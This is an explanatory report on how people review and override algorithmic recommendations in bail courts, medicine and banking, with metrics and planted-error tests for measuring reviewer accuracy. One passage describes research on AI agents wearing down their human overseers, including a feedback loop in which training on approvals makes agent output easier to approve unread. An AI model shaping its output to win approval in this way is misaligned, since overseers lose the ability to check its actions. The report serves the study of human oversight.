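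Reviewers often risk more blame for overriding a cautious recommendation than a lenient one. If a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail and the defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. At the invented desk, unnecessary home care would rarely cause an incident, but a patient who returned to hospital after a nurse had shortened the plan might. The deadline could add to the difference in blame, because the log records the name of a nurse who changes a plan but may record only the time when a preselected plan takes effect at the deadline.

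A reviewer might also feel the penalty without any outside pressure. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, people judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. McLaughlin and Spiess take the recommended action as that reference point. A reviewer who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains behaves exactly as if the penalties were 6 and 2. If the reviewer weighs losses twice as heavily, the penalties are 3 and 1, the thresholds are about 0.14 and 0.40, and the recommendation determines the decision in fewer cases.

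Studies with mock jurors suggest how outsiders assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants held radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, mock jurors were also less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Telling jurors the AI's error rate reduced the blame.

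Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Among mock jurors, 75 per cent found fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it twice. Because these were hypothetical cases, the percentages do not predict real verdicts, but they suggest that a radiologist who expects to be judged this way has a reason to agree with the AI, or at least to leave evidence of a careful second look.

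#### The effort of overriding

Overriding a recommendation can be a burden whether or not the override is correct. Polish caseworkers, for example, had to justify any change of profile. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed burden of this kind. With the values used above, a burden of 0.4 lowers the threshold after a safe recommendation from 0.25 to 0.15 and raises it after a risky one to 0.35. If the burden exceeds 1, a nurse will leave the intensive plan in place even when certain that the patient does not need it.

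An experiment with 2,784 people supports the idea that effort matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. The participants were not professionals, and no patient or defendant depended on their work, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a hospital. But it gives designers a reason to make overriding a recommendation no more work than accepting it.

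### Kentucky: new recommendations, unchanged scores

To test whether a recommendation does more than inform, researchers need a setting where people receive one without learning anything new about the case. Albright studied such a setting in Kentucky's bail courts. Within 24 hours of a person being booked into jail, a court officer described the defendant and the alleged offence by phone to a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer could also mention a risk level, which came from a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions (reproduced in McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*). The answers gave a score from 0 to 24, with 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the level but not the score.

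A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended setting no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been, since it covered about 90 per cent of all cases and they had previously set no money bail in only 32 per cent.

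Albright derives different predictions about the law's effect from two theories of why recommendations matter. If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about risk, the law should have changed nothing, since judges already had access to the risk levels. If it changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge, lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

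#### Two ways of estimating the effect

The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, while the checklist stayed the same. Albright left out offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because their disappearance from the courts could have made judges look more lenient or severe than they were.

One design, differences-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk cases, which removes the effect of anything that altered all bail decisions at the same time. Lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, an increase of about half. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

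The other design uses only cases near the border between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is very similar to one with 14, but only the first received the recommendation. After the law took effect, being just below the border raised the chance of a lenient decision by 12.7 percentage points. A gap of 6.5 percentage points already existed before the law, because judges responded to the label "high" and because defendants just above the border more often had earlier felony convictions. Subtracting it leaves about 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 40 per cent of the 16 per cent starting rate. The earlier gap is less certain than the later one, since Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

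#### Isolating the recommendation

Both results might still partly reflect the effect of learning the risk level. The law required officers and judges to discuss that level, which had previously been optional, so some judges may have first heard it in the same month as the recommendation.

To find out how much this mattered, Albright looked at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but both groups received the recommendation. The low label raised lenient decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent puts the effect of the recommendation alone at between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent for borderline cases comes from this range.

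Albright also looked at defendants accused of misdemeanours who had no points on the checklist. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these defendants posed little risk, yet the share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. New information about the defendants does not easily explain this increase.

#### Cover for the judge

Albright attributes this to liability. If a judge releases someone as recommended and that person then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. In an interview with McKay, Albright said that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The same reasoning suggests that a judge takes on more blame by releasing someone against a recommendation. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came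 partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

Cover and penalty lead to the same decisions in the threshold formula. Suppose releasing a defendant is the risky action, with the costs of 1 and 3 used earlier. If a recommendation to release reduces the judge's cost of a bad outcome from 3 to 1, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. A penalty of 2 for wrongly refusing release raises it by the same amount. We therefore can't tell from decisions alone whether judges welcomed protection or feared criticism.

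Court records do not show whether liability was the main motive, because they contain no information about what judges were thinking. Some judges may have taken the law as a statement of how much risk the public was willing to accept, and followed it out of duty. Like fear of blame, this would be an effect of the recommendation and not of the prediction, but it would call for a different response. An organisation can reduce fear of blame by protecting staff who override in good faith, but it would have less reason to discourage staff from following a policy they regard as legitimate.

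The judges also remained fairly independent. Adding 15 points to the starting rate of 31 per cent gives about 46 per cent, so they still required money bail in more than half of the cases in which the law recommended against it. But the recommendations changed about 15 in every 100 of these decisions, even though they did not take effect automatically after a deadline.

### More scrutiny before elections

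If blame matters, reviewers should follow recommendations more closely when people are watching them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, find that just before competitive partisan elections, bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote.

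A larger penalty for releasing the wrong person explains this pattern better than information does, because an approaching election does not give the algorithm more information. In the threshold formula, raising the penalty after a safe recommendation from 6 to 16 lowers the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05, so the judge detains defendants whom the same judge would have released a month earlier.

The elections may also have made judges harsher in general, whatever the algorithm recommended. For high-risk defendants, following the recommendation and being harsh lead to the same decision. Either way, the additional detentions hardly changed rates of pretrial misconduct. Angelova and colleagues conclude that such public scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. Similarly, a hospital that publicised every bad outcome to make its nurses more careful might only lead them to override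 fewer recommendations.

### When reviewers can no longer judge

Removing every penalty would not help a reviewer who has no independent view of the case. In the example with two numbers, suppose the reviewer no longer has time to look at their own number, or no longer knows how to read it. They then have only the recommendation and can do no better than follow it. If the AI goes on recommending as before, the average loss from mistakes is 0.50 per case. That is more than twice the 0.23 for a reviewer who can judge but fears the penalties, and more than the 0.375 for a capable reviewer with no AI. The exact figures depend on the assumption that the reviewer and the AI have equally good information.

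Lack of time affects reviewers most quickly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research finding that people rely on algorithms more when they must decide quickly. Beck and colleagues cite another study in which time pressure made people stick more closely to the AI's initial suggestion. An organisation can reverse this by giving reviewers fewer cases, but lost skill may take longer to restore.

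#### The colonoscopy studies

Some of the most direct evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. Doctors then used the tool in some examinations but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

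Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. If the AI caused the decline, a few months of exposure were enough to affect the skills of doctors this experienced.

But the study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and the patients before and after differed somewhat. Zhou notes that adjusting for the known differences may not have removed their influence, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to workload. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths without losing any skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in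 this study.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. The outcome was the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal, a difference well within the range of chance. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final figure was no clear improvement on their rate before AI.

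The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the study measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is removed. That would do little to help a nurse at the invented desk, who sees a preselected plan for every patient and might not choose one unaided for years. Neither study tested a setting quite like this, or whether doctors became worse at noticing an AI's mistakes.

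#### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the concern to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. The paper summarises its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer", building on a point the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and knows about the current situation. When the machine fails, the operator has to take over a difficult case while out of practice and only partly informed.

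Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this problem worse because they produce plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them. People then use shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes, and repeated requests for approval tire them. Newcomers may never acquire the skill if an agent does the work from which they would have learned it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, its output may become easier to approve without reading.

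A sceptic could reply that people learned to use search engines sensibly and will learn to supervise agents too. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and expects the user to authorise its actions. That difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Their position paper also takes part of its evidence from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. The Norwegian result is another reason for caution about how general or lasting the decline is. Their argument is strongest for work in which people never practise without the AI, since nobody would notice a decline until the AI failed.

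### When following the AI is the better choice

A reviewer who knows that the AI is usually right should usually follow it, which is a serious objection to treating acceptance as a problem. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites a finding that 90 per cent of judges in one setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly all of them could have improved their decisions by always following its advice. The paper also cites hiring research in which managers often overruled an algorithm because of personal bias, not because they had information it lacked. If the nurses at the invented desk were like these judges and managers, patients would benefit from fewer overrides.

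The Kentucky study answers part of this objection. Judges there followed the recommendations even though the method of predicting risk had not changed, and even for defendants whose low risk was obvious. Better information about defendants therefore can't explain most of the increase in lenient decisions. So if reviewers agree with an AI more often after it starts making recommendations, that isn't enough to show they have learned something from it.

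But Albright measured how judges decided and did not establish whether their decisions improved, though they may well have. Judges who fear blame only for visible mistakes will jail too many people, and a recommendation that protects them when they release someone could correct this. Albright cites an estimate that an algorithm could reduce jail populations by 42 per cent with no change in crime. McLaughlin and Spiess find that penalties for overriding a recommendation do harm or at best make no difference, but this assumes that the reviewer and the organisation agree on how serious each kind of mistake is. They accept that a penalty may improve decisions if the reviewer's view of this was wrong to begin with.

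An AI that is better on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. Suppose the record at the invented desk lists a daughter who will help at home, but the nurse has just heard that the daughter is moving away. The nurse should override the plan even if the AI is right about most patients. The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that people differ in how well they spot such cases. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of its errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. Both groups checked the same kind of AI output, so at least some of the acceptance reflected the reviewers' attitudes rather than the quality of the advice.

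## What override records show and what they hide

An override count alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes. Two teams can override equally often while one prevents errors and the other causes them. Most organisations will start with the count because their software already stores overrides, but telling the two teams apart takes a fuller log and some information that no log contains.

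### What to log

The simplest log stores the recommendation and the plan the patient received. If the two match, the case counts as accepted. At the invented discharge desk, the nurse in an accepted case may have studied the file and agreed with the AI, never opened the file, or chosen another plan that the morning recalculation erased. A log with the following entries can distinguish these cases.

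| Entry | What the invented desk would record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The preselected plan, the AI's version and the data it used | Changes in the AI between one month and the next |
| Options shown | The three plans on the screen, in order | Cases in which no suitable plan was on the screen |
| First action | The nurse's first click, or none before the deadline | Overrides that a nurse began and gave up |
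| Time spent | Minutes from opening the file to deciding | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file |
| Reason | A short code and a sentence in the nurse's own words | Facts the AI does not have |
| Approvals sought | Each request, the answer and the wait | Overrides that failed because nobody replied |
| Final outcome | The care the patient received and the patient's health afterwards | Plans that turned out to be inadequate |
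| Survival | Whether the nurse's plan was still in force at discharge | Overrides that a later system reversed |

The user's first action matters because people can change their choice before submitting it. Suppose a nurse clicks the 12-day plan, sees a box requiring a written reason, and goes back to the AI's preselected 10-day plan. The final record shows an acceptance, although the nurse disagreed with the AI. If this happens often, the form is discouraging nurses from overriding the AI.

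The experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that requiring a reason only for overrides has the same drawback. The desk could instead ask for a reason in a random sample of all cases, which would also show why nurses accept plans. It should also log any change made to a patient's data after the AI's first recommendation. Otherwise a nurse who changes the data to get a different plan, as some Polish caseworkers did, will appear to agree with the AI.

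### Four measures

With a good log, and a judgement about which recommendations were wrong, an organisation can calculate four figures:

- Override rate = overrides ÷ all recommendations
- Catch rate = overrides of wrong recommendations ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Override precision = overrides of wrong recommendations ÷ all overrides
- Net effect of review = errors that overrides correct − errors that overrides introduce

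A recommendation counts as wrong here if an expert with the information available at the time would have judged another plan clearly better. The patient's later health is a poor substitute for that judgement, since patients can get worse on a suitable plan or recover on an unsuitable one.

People may correct fewer errors than they catch. A nurse can rightly reject a plan and then replace it with another that doesn't suit the patient either.

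#### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose Team A staffs the invented desk for one year and Team B staffs it the next, with the same AI and the same mix of patients.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 800 | 800 |
| Overrides | 400 | 400 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 240 | 60 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 50 |
| Errors introduced | 160 | 340 |
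| **Override rate** | 4% | 4% |
| **Catch rate** | 30% | 7.5% |
| **Override precision** | 60% | 15% |
| **Net effect of review** | 40 fewer errors | 290 more errors |
| Errors left after review | 760 | 1,090 |

Team A's patients were slightly better off than if the nurses had accepted every recommendation, and Team B's were considerably worse off. A manager who saw only the override rate would think the teams were identical.

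Team A's margin is thin, even though most of its overrides were justified. Both teams corrected five in six of the errors they caught, and every override of a good plan produced an error. Under those conditions overrides break even when

precision × 5/6 = 1 − precision

which gives a precision of 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A team that was right in exactly half of its 400 overrides would correct about 167 errors and introduce 200.

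Team B was also better than chance at finding errors. Its nurses overrode 400 plans and 60 of them were wrong, whereas at the overall error rate of 8 per cent, a random 400 would have included about 32. The team still did harm because good plans outnumbered wrong ones by 9,200 to 800. If the AI improved, the break-even point would stay at 55 per cent, but nurses would find it harder to reach because there would be fewer errors among more good plans.

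The net effect counts all errors as equally serious, though they rarely are. Suppose too little care does three times as much harm as too much. If all of Team A's corrections removed surplus care and all its mistakes left patients with too little, its score falls from +40 to −280 (200 − 3 × 160). Team B would still do net harm in the most favourable case, in which all its corrections added missing care and all its mistakes gave surplus care (3 × 50 − 340 = −190). An organisation should therefore decide how serious each kind of error is before it compares teams.

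At five minutes a case, Team A also spends about 833 hours a year on review, or roughly 21 hours per net error avoided. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how much harm an error does.

### What a low override rate can mean

The first three measures and the AI's own error rate are connected:

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × catch rate ÷ override precision

For Team A this is 0.08 × 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.04. Someone who knows only the override rate is missing the other three quantities. A low rate can mean that the AI is seldom wrong or that reviewers seldom notice its errors. Reviewers can produce a high rate by catching errors or by discarding good advice.

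Checking every override may not show whether the AI made few mistakes or the nurses missed many. Two more versions of the desk could each have 10,000 cases and 100 overrides, 80 of them against wrong plans. In the first version the AI made 100 mistakes, so the nurses missed 20. In the second it made 2,000, so they missed 1,920. The two sets of overrides could look exactly alike, because the extra mistakes are all in plans the nurses accepted. The override rates of around 4 and 5 per cent in the Polish and Spanish systems are ambiguous in the same way.

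An auditor can draw a random sample of accepted cases and have experts judge them. In a sample of 300, the auditor would expect to find one error at most in the first version and about 58 in the second. Smaller differences are harder to detect: the same sample would contain about 17 or 18 errors for Team A and 23 for Team B, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. For Team A, the auditor could estimate the catch rate from 300 cases only as between about 23 and 44 per cent. Where mistakes are rare, the auditor can learn the catch rate from fewer cases by using planted errors, which are recommendations that testers make wrong on purpose under safe conditions.

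#### Review time

Time spent on a file can expose some reviews that can't have been real, since nobody reads a four-page file in three seconds. Otherwise it is weak evidence of how careful a review was, because an experienced nurse may need only half a minute for a routine case, and a nurse who is called away may leave a file open for forty minutes.

Recorded review time may also measure the wrong activity. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a US bail court where hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The judges had usually decided beforehand, from a written report, and used the hearing to announce the decision, so timing the hearings would not have shown how carefully they read the reports.

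### Judging overrides when outcomes are missing

The finding mentioned earlier, that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, comes from a study by Angelova and colleagues. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges at a court in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

Judges received two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16 per cent of cases with the highest new-arrest score and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the release recommendations and 54 per cent of the detention recommendations, or 18 per cent overall.

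The researchers could only partly tell from the records whether those overrides helped. When a judge released someone the algorithm would have detained, the court later learned whether that person missed a hearing or was arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. But if the judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, nobody could learn whether that person would have committed misconduct. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

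Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score can underestimate their risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judging, that judges also respond to things the score leaves out. If judges detained people because of a real danger that the algorithm missed, those people were riskier than their scores suggest.

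Without knowing what detained defendants would have done if released, we can't tell how many judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues first assumed that none of these defendants would have committed misconduct, and then that all of them would have. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

#### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

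The second difficulty is that judges may override for two reasons. One may think the algorithm has misjudged a particular defendant. Another may accept its ranking of defendants but want to release more people in general, which is a difference of values, not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, in three steps.

1. Take a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants. Rank all defendants by risk score and pick out the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. These are the people the algorithm would have released if it had been as lenient as the judge.
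2. Estimate how many people in that group would have committed misconduct if the court had released all of them. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so all judges saw similar defendants, but some released nearly everyone in the group and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to the point where a judge would have released everyone.
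3. Subtract this estimate from the judge's actual misconduct rate. A positive result means that the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made decisions less accurate.

The algorithm recommended releasing a little over 80 per cent of defendants, and for that group the line ended at a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent. A judge who released the same share of people and saw 16 per cent of them commit misconduct would be 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

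On average, judges were 2.4 points worse. After allowing for chance variation in each judge's figures, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points) and that 69 per cent did worse than someone who released the same number of people at random. The second estimate is less certain (standard error 14.1 points).

The second result sounds impossible, but the averages show how it can happen. Among the people judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. If the court had released everyone, the estimate is 14.7 per cent. So the people the judges detained were, on average, less risky than the people they let go. (Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free.)

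#### How far to trust the result

The method assumes that the line in the second step is roughly straight and that we know what the judges were trying to achieve. Angelova and colleagues tested both assumptions. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for every possible misconduct rate among the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91 per cent. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for fairness.

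The judges' task was unusually narrow, however, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A nurse who arranges aftercare considers the risk of readmission, but also what the patient wants, whether the family can cope and how many visits the home-care company can provide. If researchers scored that nurse on readmissions alone, they would count some reasonable decisions as mistakes.

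The invented desk's records also have a wider gap than the court's. Each patient receives one plan, so nobody sees how the same patient would have done on another. If a nurse replaces a 10-day plan with a 20-day plan and the patient recovers, the 10-day plan might have been enough. The bail method suggests a partial remedy. A nurse who gives everyone more care will probably see fewer readmissions, so a fair comparison is between the nurse's plans and the AI's plans at the same total number of care days. This works only if patients reach nurses more or less at random.

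Another remedy is to have two experienced clinicians judge a sample of files without knowing what the AI recommended or what the nurse did. They need the whole file, because a log without reasons doesn't show whether a doctor who overrode a drug interaction warning was careless or knew that the patient had taken both drugs for years without trouble. They should work separately at first. If they disagree about one file in five, the desk can't measure its nurses' mistakes very precisely.

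### What set the better judges apart

About 10 per cent of the bail judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The log could not have identified them, because they overrode about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference either. The only characteristic that made a detectable difference was past work as a police officer. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

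That left the information in the written reports that the algorithm did not use, which included a description of the charges, the defendant's address, and warnings from court staff, for example about a threat to a witness. Angelova and colleagues tested how judges used these details by training a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only the information the first algorithm had. The better judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that the details helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so for them the details mostly added noise.

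The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings from court staff. They also reacted more strongly than the better judges after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

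This part of the evidence is less firm than the main result. There were only 62 judges, and the survey records how they said they made decisions, which may differ from how they made them. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the top 10 per cent. The researchers counted a judge as better if the estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so some judges in that group probably did worse than the algorithm.

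This imprecision makes it hard to rate individual reviewers. The judges handled about 610 cases each on average, too few to judge most of them individually. If 25 nurses shared the 10,000 cases at the invented desk, each would have 400 a year and perhaps 16 overrides, so a ranking of the nurses would mostly reflect luck. Differences between reviewers can still be real, since judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

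Research in other fields, which Angelova and colleagues summarise, is similarly mixed. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. A count of departures doesn't show whether they came from ignorance or expertise.

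### How often judges override

Judges override recommendations far more often than reviewers in the Polish and Spanish systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found high override rates in all three of the main studies of real judges they reviewed. In the only randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received an algorithm's recommendations followed them about 70 per cent of the time. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges who received no recommendations.

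Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on algorithms too much. They add that in Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations on judges fell over time. But a judge can follow 70 per cent of recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones. These judges also had to make a decision in every case, and override rates may well be lower where the recommendation is the default action.

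The Virginia research also shows why the direction of overrides matters. Judges departed from the recommendations in favour of people who were married or employed, among others, but their departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. A single figure for all overrides would hide this difference, and the net effect would also hide it if errors that favoured one group cancelled out errors that harmed another.

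### How banks track overrides in both directions

Banks dealt with overrides long before courts did, because they have used credit scores for decades. *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, distinguishes two kinds of override. In a high-side override, the bank refuses a card to an applicant who scores above the cut-off, and in a low-side override, it approves one for an applicant who scores below it.

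Low-side and high-side overrides leave different evidence, much as release and detention do. The bank finds out whether a customer repays after a low-side override, but after a high-side override it usually can't tell whether the customer would have repaid, because it never lent the money. A bank that judged its staff only by loans that went bad would notice those who approve too many people but miss those who refuse too many.

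The OCC describes how a bank can test its low-side overrides by comparing customers approved from slightly below the cut-off with customers slightly above it. If staff had good reasons for the overrides, the customers below the cut-off should repay better. The OCC warns in its handbook that loans below the cut-off often perform worse in practice.

The test may rest on very little data, as in the handbook's own example. There, 5 per cent of loans went bad among borrowers scoring 650 to 674, and 8 per cent among those scoring 625 to 649. If the cut-off were 650, the overrides in the lower band would fail the test. But staff approved only 60 of the 410 applicants in that band, so about five loans went bad, when three would have matched the higher band's rate. The difference is about two loans, and a bank should hesitate to discipline anyone over so few.

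According to the OCC, banks typically break overrides down by reason, sales channel, score band and the employee who approved the credit, and set limits for both kinds of override. Too many overrides can make the score less useful and may be a sign of illegal discrimination. Banks also keep a dated record of events that could affect the figures, such as a new cut-off, a change in override policy or a recession. The invented desk would need such a record too, because if overrides doubled in March, the cause might be a new version of the AI, a new head nurse or an outbreak of flu.

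A low number of overrides can also be a warning. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, published in June 2026, makes this point about exceptions to a bank's lending policy. Many exceptions may mean the bank is taking too much risk or the policy is too strict, while having none may mean the policy is too loose or too vague to break.

The same handbook describes how automated lending systems sort applications into four groups: approve automatically, decline automatically, recommend approval and recommend refusal. Staff usually see only the last two, which can distort any override rate. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, handles 9,000 automatically, and its staff override 100 of the other 1,000. The override rate is 1 per cent of all applications but 10 per cent of those staff reviewed. Both figures are correct, and a bank should report both, since the first measures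 how much staff change overall and the second how often they disagree with the recommendations they review.

American bank regulators now give less guidance on overrides. In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 OCC bulletin that told banks to review how their overrides performed. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), calls for banks to compare a model's output with real results but has no passage on overrides. It is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Neither the April list of withdrawn documents nor the June list in the OCC's *Credit Risk* (2026) includes the credit card handbook.

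Banks also use overrides to improve the score. The OCC notes that if staff keep overriding for the same reason, the model may be missing something important. At the invented desk, nurses might repeatedly lengthen care for patients who live alone, and the developers could then give the AI information about who lives alone. But they should first check that those overrides were right. If they trained the AI on Team B's 400 overrides, it would learn to make the nurses' mistakes, and the override rate would fall because the AI and the nurses agreed.

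## Testing reviewers with planted errors and randomised recommendations

A tester who plants errors knows in advance which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of them reviewers miss. Some decisions have no wrong answer to plant. For those, the tester can choose the recommendation at random and measure how much it affects people's choices.

### The steps of a planted-error test

A test at the invented discharge desk could go as follows.

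1. Choose realistic errors. Experts go through old cases and collect mistakes the AI really made, including some that nurses let through. If testers plant only absurd plans, the catch rate will look better than it is.
2. Make sure no error can take effect. The screen shows a wrong plan while the ordering system holds the right one. If the nurse lets the wrong plan stand, the right one goes out at 5 p.m. If the nurse picks a different plan, that choice goes out as usual. A clinician outside the desk keeps a list of the planted cases, in case someone on the ward reads the wrong plan to the patient.
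3. Hide the timing. The hospital can tell nurses that it runs such tests, but not when. A planted case has to arrive by the same route and in the same format as any other.
4. Spread the errors over the shift, the nurses and the kinds of patient. Drawing the times at random prevents a cluster on quiet mornings, when nurses have the most time to look.
5. Set the number of planted errors before starting, so that nobody stops the test as soon as the result looks good.
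6. Debrief. The testers show the nurses which cases were planted and what was wrong with them, and ask what the nurses noticed at the time. They report results for the team. If managers punished individual misses, nurses would learn to override whenever they were in doubt, and good plans would suffer.

The number in the fifth step depends on how precise the answer has to be. If *p* is the catch rate the tester expects and *d* is the acceptable margin of error, a 95 per cent confidence interval needs about

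*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

For an expected catch rate of 15 per cent and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the test requires 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.0025, or 196, planted errors.

| Expected catch rate | Needed for a margin of 5 points | Needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 196 | 49 |
| 30% | 323 | 81 |
| 50% | 385 | 97 |

A tester with no idea what to expect should use the bottom row, since a rate of 50 per cent needs the most cases.

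The desk handles 27 patients a day, so at one planted error a day the test would take 28 weeks. It would also raise the number of wrong plans on the screen from about two a day to about three, and nurses who see more errors may start looking harder for them. Planting one error every second day would disturb the work less but take 13 months, and the AI might change in that time.

The 196 planted errors are enough to judge the team, but if 25 nurses share them, each gets about eight, which is far too few to rank individual nurses. Comparing catch rates between parts of a shift also takes more planted errors than estimating one overall rate. With about 100 early in the shift and 100 late, the desk would usually detect a fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 per cent. To detect a fall from 17 to 12 per cent, it would need nearly 800 in each part.

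Planting errors is still more efficient than auditing accepted cases. With 300 planted errors, the desk could place Team A's catch rate between about 25 and 35 per cent, which is about half as wide as the range from auditing 300 accepted cases.

The test measures only the catch rate, so nurses who overrode every plan would get a perfect score. The desk should therefore also record how often the same nurses override unaltered plans, and have experts judge a sample of those overrides.

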